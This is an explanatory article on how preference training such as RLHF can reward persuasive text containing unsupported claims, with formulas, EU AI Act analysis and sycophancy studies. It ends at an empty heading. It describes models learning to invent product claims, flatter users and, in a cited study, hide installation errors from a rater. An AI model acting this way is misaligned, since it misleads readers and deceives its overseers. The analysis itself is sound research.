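# Preference Feedback on Persuasive Writing and the Reward for Manipulation

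## How comparisons between texts train a model, and what counts as manipulation

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast body of existing writing and then train it further to answer requests well. In part of this further training, a person, or sometimes another language model, compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to write more like the chosen answer. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

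When a model is asked to summarize a court judgment, the better of two summaries is roughly the more accurate and readable one. Advertisements, campaign leaflets and fundraising letters are meant to persuade, and the most persuasive text may not be the most informative. A developer who trains a model on which of two advertisements won may therefore be teaching it to write good advertisements or to mislead. Which of these it learns depends largely on the criterion for winning and on what the judge could check.

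### From a choice to a score

Take an invented case. A small online shop asks a model for an advertisement for a desk lamp and pastes in the product sheet. The sheet gives the lamp's power, 9 watts, and has nothing on how long the lamp lasts. The model writes three drafts:

- the accurate draft: "A desk lamp that runs on 9 watts."
- the puffed draft: "The loveliest light a desk could wish for, on 9 watts."
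- the invented draft: "Light your desk for 20 years, on 9 watts."

A judge reads two of these texts and chooses one. The record of that choice, called a preference comparison, contains the request, the chosen text and the rejected text, but usually not the reason for the choice.

Developers collect many such records and use them to train a reward model, which gives any text a score predicting how well it would fare with the judges. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. The developer takes a language model that can already follow instructions and adds a small extra output, so that it reads a request together with an answer and returns a single number. Training then sets the numbers so that winners tend to score above losers. The link between scores and choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

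P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that a judge prefers text A to text B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A − r_B, so adding ten points to every text's score would change no prediction. The function σ converts this difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each text has an even chance of being preferred. A text with a one-point lead is preferred about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88%. The formula can also be used to estimate scores from choices. If shoppers choose the invented draft over the accurate one 73 times in 100, the best-fitting score for the invented draft is one point higher.

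To fit the scores, the developer computes a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for each comparison and adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty. The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen text scores one point higher than the rejected text and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training makes its largest corrections where the current scores got the choice wrong. The calculation does not include whether either text is true. If the shop's request included the product sheet, the reward model receives the sheet with each draft and could learn to give lower scores to drafts with claims that aren't on the sheet, but only if the judges tended to reject such drafts.

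Judges also disagree with each other. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report an agreement rate of 76% among the annotators whom OpenAI selected for training GPT-3, and 63% among Anthropic's. A reward model that gives each text a single score can't represent two groups of readers with different tastes. If half the judges love the puffed draft and half can't stand it, it gets a middling score.

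Once a developer has a reward model, there are several ways to use it:

- In best-of-N selection, the model writes some number N of drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change.
- In fine-tuning on winning drafts, also known as rejection sampling, the developer goes on to train the model to imitate its own high-scoring drafts.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's internal settings to make high-scoring wording more likely, over and over.

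Another common method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the pairs of chosen and rejected texts without a separate reward model.

These methods differ in optimisation pressure, which is how strongly they push a model towards high-scoring texts and away from its earlier behaviour. Picking the best of four drafts applies little pressure. A long run of reinforcement learning can apply a great deal, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert explains that the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and that a model trained hard enough on a proxy will over-optimise it. Under this pressure, a trait of the writing becomes stronger or weaker according to its covariance with the score, even if nobody had that trait in mind. For example, if invented product lifetimes helped lamp advertisements win comparisons,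 the model may also invent lifetimes when it advertises kettles.

### What was the judge asked?

Developers ask judges at least three different versions of the question "Which text is better?", and the answers can all end up in the same format.

A quality rating is a judgement of how well a text does the job requested, made by either the requester or a hired rater. Raters often work from written criteria. Lodoen and Orchard describe three common ones, "helpful", "honest" and "harmless", where honesty covers both being accurate and expressing uncertainty appropriately.

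An audience reward is based on whether a text moved its readers to buy, vote, click or change a belief. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that marketers already test slogans against each other online, and that click-through rates could likewise be used to optimise a model quickly. They also cite work in which language models' judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with people's, so a simulated audience of models is an inexpensive source of the same signal.

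An approval reward depends on how satisfied a user says they are with an assistant's answer. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT shows a user two replies and asks which one they prefer. Lodoen and Orchard presume that such choices are used to train later reward models. The shop owner who asked for the lamp advertisement might prefer one draft but rate the other higher for quality, because liking a text is different from judging how well it meets a brief.

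The three drafts could come out in a different order each time:

| Question | Judge | Possible order, best first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating | A hired rater with the product sheet | Accurate, puffed, invented | The rater checks the drafts against the sheet and finds no 20-year life |
| Audience reward | Shoppers who see only the advertisement | Invented, puffed, accurate | A long life is a good reason to buy, and shoppers cannot tell that it is made up |
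| Approval reward | The shop owner | Puffed, accurate, invented | The owner enjoys the praise and worries about having to honour a 20-year promise |

Each of these orders could come out differently. A rater who lacks the product sheet, or is rushing through many drafts, might well put the invented draft first, because a specific number looks like good copywriting. Shoppers who have bought a few disappointing lamps might distrust the number and prefer the plain draft. So what a model learns depends on the judge's information and the time available to use it, as well as on the question asked.

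### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, such as a threat of violence. They distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, which they treat as another kind of persuasion. Rationally persuasive text is likely to change what people believe or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative text is likely to change it "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information" (heuristics are mental shortcuts), in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making.

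Neither definition depends on what the writer intended. This makes them easier to apply to trained models, since many accounts of manipulation require an intention to manipulate, and researchers disagree about whether a language model can have intentions. But El-Sayed and colleagues admit that manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate persuasion in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Jones and Bergen also see no clear line between the two when someone uses facts selectively to support a case, which is most of what advocates do.

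A shorter working definition is that manipulation is influence that works by misleading people, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them reasons they could check. The accurate lamp draft gives a shopper something to check. The invented draft misleads, and El-Sayed and colleagues list "unsubstantiated guarantees" as a manipulative strategy. The puffed draft is hard to classify, since it offers no real reason to buy but would fool very few people.

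Suppose the lamp does last 20 years. The shopper who believed the invented draft has lost nothing, but they chose the lamp because of a claim the shop had no basis for. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this a process harm, meaning damage to the way someone decides, as opposed to an outcome harm such as wasted money. An audience reward measures neither kind of harm, because it depends on whether the shopper bought the lamp and not on how the advertisement persuaded them.

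Rewarding a model for persuading people may not reward manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured manipulation and persuasive success separately. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and recorded whether participants changed their beliefs or behavior. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict success. Where manipulative wording does not persuade people, rewarding a model for persuading its audience does not favor such wording. The results also differed between subjects and between countries, so a reward that is harmless in one setting may not be in another.

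### Lies and their neighbours

Misleading writing takes several forms, and they need separate names because a fact-checker can catch some of them and not others.

Under a widely accepted definition that Jones and Bergen quote, a lie is a statement by someone who does not believe it and who intends another person to believe it. If the shop had tested the lamp, watched it fail after four years and printed "20 years" anyway, that would be a lie. It is hard to prove that a language model's text contains a lie, because that requires knowing what the model believes, if it believes anything. Researchers can more easily establish that a text contains an unsupported claim, which is a factual statement that the information available to the writer does not back, whether or not it is true. The lamp's 20-year life is an unsupported claim, as anyone can confirm from the product sheet.

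Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, is harder to catch. For example, an advertisement can truthfully say "Not one customer has ever returned this lamp" when the lamp has just gone on sale and nobody has had time to return it. A rater who checks the advertisement sentence by sentence will pass it, and so will an automatic checker that compares claims with a list of facts. The EU's top court has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the buyer's decision.

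Puffery is vague praise that makes no checkable claim, like "the loveliest light a desk could wish for". Courts tend to treat it as opinion rather than fact. Training that rewards puffery would make a model's writing gushing and uninformative, which is bad, but not as bad as making it false.

Pressure makes the reader feel anxious or rushed, as in "Two left. Order tonight or go on ruining your eyes." A statement that pressures someone can be true, and if the shop has only two lamps left, a shopper may be glad to know. It becomes manipulative when the scarcity is fake or when fear takes the place of a reason. El-Sayed and colleagues list fearmongering, threats and pressure to conform among the strategies to watch for.

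### What European law forbids

The ban on manipulation in the European Union's AI Act is narrower than the researchers' definitions. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling or using an AI system that influences people by subliminal means, which they do not consciously notice, or by "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must also have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have. The result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, someone "significant harm". Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A 2026 amending regulation added two prohibitions on sexual imagery to the same article but left the manipulation clause unchanged.

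In its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission says the ban can cover a system that manipulates people without any human intending it, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. One way this can happen, according to the guidelines, is that reinforcement learning from human feedback "can be 'gamed' through manipulative techniques". The guidelines offer no evidence on how often it happens, and they do not bind the courts. In its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

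The requirement of significant harm keeps most advertising outside the ban. A lamp that fails sixteen years early would hardly count as significant harm, and the shop's invented claim falls under ordinary consumer law, which has no such threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also reads the guidelines as allowing emotional appeals under the ban if they are transparent and come with accurate information. A model could therefore write a lot of copy that is manipulative in the researchers' sense without its developer breaching Article 5.

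### Persuasion as a legitimate request

The Act's drafters wanted to protect ordinary persuasion. According to *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising should not count as manipulative in themselves if they comply with the applicable law. Ordinary persuasion is worth protecting outside commerce too. Charities need appeals, job applicants need cover letters, and a political party that wants voters to accept a proposal owes them reasons for it. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly pay for persuasion in coaching and weight management because they want help doing what they already mean to do. AI developers' own rules for their models also allow persuasive essays on request.

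A one-sided text does not deceive anyone who knows what it is. Readers expect an advertisement to make the best case for the lamp, and a model that gave the shop a balanced review of rival lamps would fail at the job. Refusing all such work would deprive people of a useful service and would not address the problem with the invented figure of 20 years, which is that nothing supports it. The model can give the shop the accurate draft, a livelier accurate draft, or the invented one, and it will tend to write whichever kind its training rewarded.

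## The mathematics of rewarding whatever readers prefer

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact formula for how preference training makes traits associated with high scores more common. The paper focuses on sycophancy, particularly models agreeing with users who have a fact wrong, but the formula applies to any trait that can be given a number, including whether an advertisement contains an unsupported claim.

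### How scores change the mix of drafts

Shapira and colleagues start with a base model, meaning the model as it was before preference training, and a fixed reward r(y) for each text y that it might write. Training looks for a new mix of texts that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, base model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new mix has moved from the old one. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes it cheaper to move away from the base model. (Many other papers use β for the weight of the penalty, in which case a large β means weak pressure.)

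This problem has a known solution. Training multiplies each text's old probability by e^(βr), then divides everything by a number Z so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

new(y) = base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's texts. Now let g(y) be 1 if a text contains an unsupported claim and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of g is the share of texts with such a claim. Under the new model this average equals the old average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives the paper's Theorem 1:

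new average of g − old average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if texts with the trait have a higher e^(βr) on average than texts without it. Since Z is positive, training makes the trait more common exactly when the covariance is positive.

The derivation assumes only that g stays within fixed limits, so g could just as well record flattery or the presence of the word "lovely". The trait doesn't have to cause the high scores either. If the drafts with invented lifetimes happen to have the best rhythm, and the judges care only about rhythm, invented lifetimes will still spread.

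*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a closely related formula, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, to follow a trait through training step by step. At each step, the trait's average changes by the covariance between the trait and how much each answer's probability grew. The paper's simulations kept the rewards fixed and varied how the trait was distributed among the possible answers. The average reward followed the same path every time, but the trait's average followed different paths.

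### The lamp in numbers

For a trait that is either present or absent, the theorem reduces to a comparison of two groups:

change in the rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the old rate, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among texts with the trait, and m₀ is the same average among texts without it. The factor p × (1 − p) is zero if the base model never shows the trait or always does. So a model that never invents a lifetime won't start doing so through this reweighting alone, but one that does it occasionally might end up doing it constantly.

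Suppose the shop's model invents a lifetime for the lamp in 20% of its drafts, and shoppers prefer a draft with an invented lifetime to one without in 60% of comparisons. For simplicity, assume that all drafts with an invented lifetime have one score and all the others have another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

Set the lower score to zero. At β = 1, e^(βr) is 1.5 for the invented drafts and 1 for the rest, so Z is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. The new rate is 0.3/1.1, or 27%. In terms of odds, the invented claim starts at 1 to 4, and each extra unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.5. The table gives the rate of invented claims for this win rate and two others:

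| Pressure | Invented claim wins 60% | Invented claim wins 50% | Invented claim wins 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 27% | 20% | 17% |
| β = 5 | 65% | 20% | 8% |
| β = 10 | 94% | 20% | 3% |

A mild preference among shoppers for the invented draft leads the model to write one nearly every time. The right-hand column could describe raters who have the product sheet. They still pick the invented draft in 45% of comparisons, but that is low enough to make the model's rate of invention fall instead of rise.

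These are the rates at the mathematical optimum. Real reinforcement learning only approximates it, and a short run would stop somewhere along the way.

### Which comparisons matter

A judge who compares two invented drafts, or two drafts without an invented claim, reveals nothing about how the two groups compare with each other. Only mixed pairs do that. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic:

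B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that judges prefer the text with the trait. If the reward model can reproduce the judges' probabilities exactly, B equals the gap between the two groups' average scores. Under weak optimisation pressure, the trait then becomes more common if B is positive and less common if B is negative. In the lamp example, every mixed pair has P = 0.6, so B is 0.405.

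B can be negative even if texts with the trait win most of their comparisons, because a few texts that almost always lose can outweigh many that win slightly more often than not. Suppose nine in ten of the invented drafts promise 20 years and win 60% of their mixed pairs, while the rest promise 500 years and win 1%. The invented drafts still win 54% of the time overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so very gentle training would make invented lifetimes rarer.

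Stronger training would not solve the problem. It removes the 500-year drafts first, but once β passes about 0.1, the 20-year drafts push the overall rate of invention back above 20%. At β = 5 the rate is 63%, almost as high as it would be if there had been no 500-year drafts. When judges catch only absurd inventions, training on their preferences teaches the model to write plausible ones.

### Picking the best of several drafts

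Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the base model's texts that score no higher than the text in question. The formula uses only the ranking of the texts, so the size of the score gaps doesn't matter. The proof assumes that no two texts tie, so each lamp draft gets a tiny random bonus to break ties. Every draft with an invented lifetime then outranks every draft without one, and the best of four will contain an invented lifetime unless all four lack one, which has a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The rate of invented lifetimes therefore rises from 20% to 59%.

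That's a big jump for such mild selection, and it would be just as big if shoppers preferred the invented drafts 51% of the time. The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumption that the two groups' scores never overlap. Real scores do overlap, so the jump would usually be smaller.

### Where the prediction can go wrong

Under high pressure, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose that, among the lamp drafts without an invented claim, one in a hundred has a brilliant line and scores 3, while the rest still score 0. At β = 1 the rate of invented claims rises to 24%, but at β = 2 it falls to 10%, because training has begun to concentrate on the drafts with the brilliant line.

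Extreme scores can also make things worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The model writes two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature. The more acceptable of the two common outputs gets the higher reward, so the reward model looks sensible. But the rare output scores highest because of the irrelevant feature, and strong optimisation moves the model towards that output.

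Another limit is that people's choices may not fit any single set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four texts in which B is 0.316, yet the best-fitting scores are 0.066 lower on average for the texts with the trait. They prove that the gap is still guaranteed to be positive if B exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the guarantee requires a B above 0.22 when the average error is two percentage points, and above 0.56 when it is five. The lamp's B of 0.405 is high enough only for the smaller error.

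The analysis also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. With limited data, a reward model might never learn to check a draft against its product sheet, even if the judges did. More data would help with that and with random disagreement between judges, but not with a preference that the judges share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) finds that independent errors shrink as comparisons accumulate, while a systematic shift can carry over into the reward model and then into the trained model. The size of this effect in real systems is not yet known.

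Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models and found score gaps in favour of agreement. They tested questions where the user had suggested an answer or challenged one, but not advertisements. The theorem gives the condition to look for in persuasive writing, but someone still has to measure whether it holds there.

### Judges who see only part of the facts

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer a worse, sycophantic response because they find agreement supportive or share the user's mistake. With advertisements, judges may prefer the worse text because they haven't seen the product sheet.

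*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on feedback from a rater who sees only part of the facts. The rater forms a belief about what happened and chooses whatever looks best on average under that belief. Standard training assumes the rater saw everything, so it rewards the model for how good its behaviour looks.

In the lamp example, suppose a shopper thinks a promise of 20 years has a 20% chance of being true. A lamp that really lasts 20 years is worth two points to them, and an ordinary lamp, which they get if the promise is false, is worth zero. The invented draft is then worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points more than the accurate one, which gives it a win rate of 60%. So even a shopper this skeptical can produce the numbers in the first column of the table. If the shopper also takes off one point for a false promise, the advantage becomes 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4,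 and the win rate drops to 40%.

Lang and colleagues compare the model that training produces with the one that would really be best, and define two ways in which it can be worse:

- Deceptive inflation means that the model makes raters overestimate its work by more, and its work looks better to them as a result.
- Overjustification means that the model makes raters underestimate its work by less, but does worse work in order to reassure them.

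"When Your AIs Deceive You: Challenges of Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning from Human ..." (Lang et al., 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a model does. It proves that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, a model whose behaviour looks optimal to the rater but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means leading the rater to overestimate its performance more than a truly optimal model would. Overjustification means sacrificing actual performance to keep the rater from underestimating it. The result extends to direct preference optimisation.

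The main example is an agent installing graphics software while a rater reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log with no messages might mean that the agent never attempted part of the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to hide its errors. In simulations, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In another example, the rater is too suspicious of a log with no messages, and the agent learns to print a long one that the rater would rather not read. The advertising equivalent might be an honest lamp advertisement with more test certificates than readers want.

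The problem disappears if the rater is an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the model behaves, but Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. In the lamp example, raters would have to know how often the current model invents lifetimes and keep adjusting as training changed that rate.

A developer can sometimes correct for what raters don't know. When Lang and colleagues told the learning system what the rater believed, the agent learned the best behaviour in three of four simulated settings. In other cases, even unlimited comparisons don't determine what the rater values. Suppose a promise has a 0.2 chance of being true. A shopper who gains two points from a true promise and loses nothing from a false one expects 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, and a shopper who gains six and loses one also expects 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 points. Both make the same choices, so a developer can't tell from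 those choices alone how much either shopper minds false promises.

### The case that honesty wins

Economists have an older argument for the opposite conclusion. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller who knows a product's quality can gain by not disclosing it. The seller in this model has no competitors or repeat customers, and so has a strong incentive to mislead buyers.

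Imagine a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, and buyers can count them afterwards. If the seller says "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, the seller does best to state the exact number.

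Under this argument, often called unravelling, an audience reward would be fairly harmless. If a lamp advertisement left out the lamp's lifetime, shoppers would assume it was short, so the winning advertisement would give the real figure. Paltering would fail too, because a sufficiently sceptical shopper who was told that no customer has ever returned the lamp would guess that nobody has bought one yet.

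*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory of "persuasion games", in which sellers give buyers verifiable information. Grossman points out that some claims can't be verified, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" is too vague. If quality is too hard to describe or check, a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead of a statement about quality.

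Real people are less sceptical than the argument requires. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the argument in a laboratory with 324 participants. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

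About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed their number, but most of those with a 2 did not. Hiding a 2 was the most profitable choice because receivers guessed too high when a sender revealed nothing. After 45 rounds without feedback, behaviour still hadn't reached the full disclosure that the theory predicts, but it did when participants swapped roles at random and learned the true number after every round. Lamp buyers get no such feedback, since they learn how long a lamp lasts only years later, if they notice, and people hired to compare advertisements never learn it.

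### How far a rational reader can be moved

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a persuader who can't lie but doesn't have to reveal everything. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report the full result honestly.

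The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent defendants. It points to guilt in 60% of cases and is right in half of those, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

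The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases, because a rational judge's belief in guilt must average the initial 30%, and each conviction requires a belief of at least 50%. The judge's verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as with no investigation. So a persuader with a lot of control over the evidence can take most of the benefit of the information, but can't make a rational reader's decisions worse on average.

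Hiding evidence may not help the persuader. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who can run extra tests in private and reveal only chosen results. If the sender would be tempted to do this, and the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender always does worse than one who could commit to reporting every result.

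### When the writer can invent facts

Both arguments assume that the truth limits what the persuader can say. Grossman states that lying is impossible in the model, so a seller chooses only how much of the truth to tell. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result. This assumption fails for a language model, which can write "20 years" about any lamp.

If the prosecutor could make up reports, every report would point to guilt. A judge who knew this would ignore the reports and acquit everyone, while a judge who still trusted them would convict everyone and be wrong 70% of the time. Inventing facts therefore helps a writer only while enough readers believe them. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the case where some reports are honest, others are dictated by a policy maker, and the reader can't tell which are which.

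Grossman argues that even when sellers might lie, honest ones will back their claims with a warranty if checking is free, and buyers will treat any claim without one as silence. But preference training usually records a shopper's choice long before a 20-year warranty could be tested, and the shop pays any refund or fine, which doesn't change the draft's score.

Even perfect scepticism would only partly solve the problem. If shoppers ignored the "20 years" claim entirely, they would choose the draft containing it half the time. B would then be zero, and the rate of invented claims would stay at 20% however much the developer trained. For the rate to fall, judges have to penalise text for making unsupported claims.

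## What raters and reward models favour in a text

Researchers can look at which texts people and reward models score highly to find out whether these judges penalise unsupported claims. This doesn't require training a model.

### Confident texts and missed errors

One early test included a task much like the lamp advertisement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked language models to write compelling descriptions of Amazon products from their titles and specifications. They also asked for news summaries and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including factual errors and inconsistency (changing or misrepresenting information in the request). Neither category quite covers an unsupported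 claim like the lamp's 20 years, which the product sheet neither states nor contradicts.

Factual errors and inconsistencies both lowered the overall score, but by much less than a refusal to answer. The raters' general impression of a text also affected how many errors they found in it. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request, and raters marked these as less factual, even though the mismatch did not make their facts any less true.

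In a second experiment, a hidden instruction told the models either to be cautious and uncertain or to "respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers again looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals:

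| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, and the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious texts, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive texts.

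The researchers' 300 texts covered five instructions, about 60 texts each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which could have biased them. But the gap between them and the crowdworkers is large even for texts written with no instruction about tone, so the bias would have to be large to explain it.

A third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each text was. These ratings correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness made texts seem better or whether good texts seemed more assertive. Either way, a developer who collects only quality ratings will reward persuasive-sounding text to some extent. But raters who had to look for specific errors first gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely.

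Reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader of a standard ranking, on questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and compared the scores. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

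An advertisement can be accurate without hedging, as the 9-watt draft is. The bias matters more when a claim needs a qualifier to be accurate, as in "this supplement may help some people" or "this policy would probably shorten waiting times". A writer who drops the "may" or "probably" gets a higher score for a less accurate sentence.

### Agreement and accuracy

Persuasive writers often flatter their readers' existing beliefs, and researchers have studied how judges respond to agreement more than how they respond to sales claims. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a public comparison dataset by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature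 changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the others stayed the same.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a response winning a comparison, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can turn a small edge into a large one. In the lamp example, a 56% win rate for invented lifetimes would raise their share from 20% to 45% at β = 5.

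Sharma and colleagues then tested agreement directly against accuracy. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user states one and asks for a comment. There were three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, which says the user is wrong without giving details
- an explained correction, which also says why
- a sycophantic reply, which argues convincingly that the user is right

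To make the sycophantic replies as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections said so little. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies. But for the hardest misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

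Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, had not written the messages, and presumably did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Much like a shopper with no product sheet, they could judge only by the quality of the argument.

The reward model also selected sycophantic answers when truthful ones were available. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 of its replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used the reward model to select the best one. About 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic. With a judge that always preferred truthful replies, the figure would have been about 25%.

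More recent work gives a more mixed picture. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid, in three public sets of comparisons:

- HH-RLHF, the Anthropic set that Sharma and colleagues used, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own
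- Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers
- Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries in order to study differences in values

The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
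|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three sets. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery. But a reward model could still learn from those cases to favour agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

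The 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena is the most worrying figure. Its voters are real users judging answers to their own messages, and they strongly favoured the more agreeable answer when their moral or interpersonal claims were invalid. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a request also judges the answers. However, the three sets differ in many other ways, which could also explain the result. If the conjecture holds for commercial writing, a shop owner would be a worse judge of their own lamp advertisement than a stranger with the same product sheet.

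### What reward models score highly

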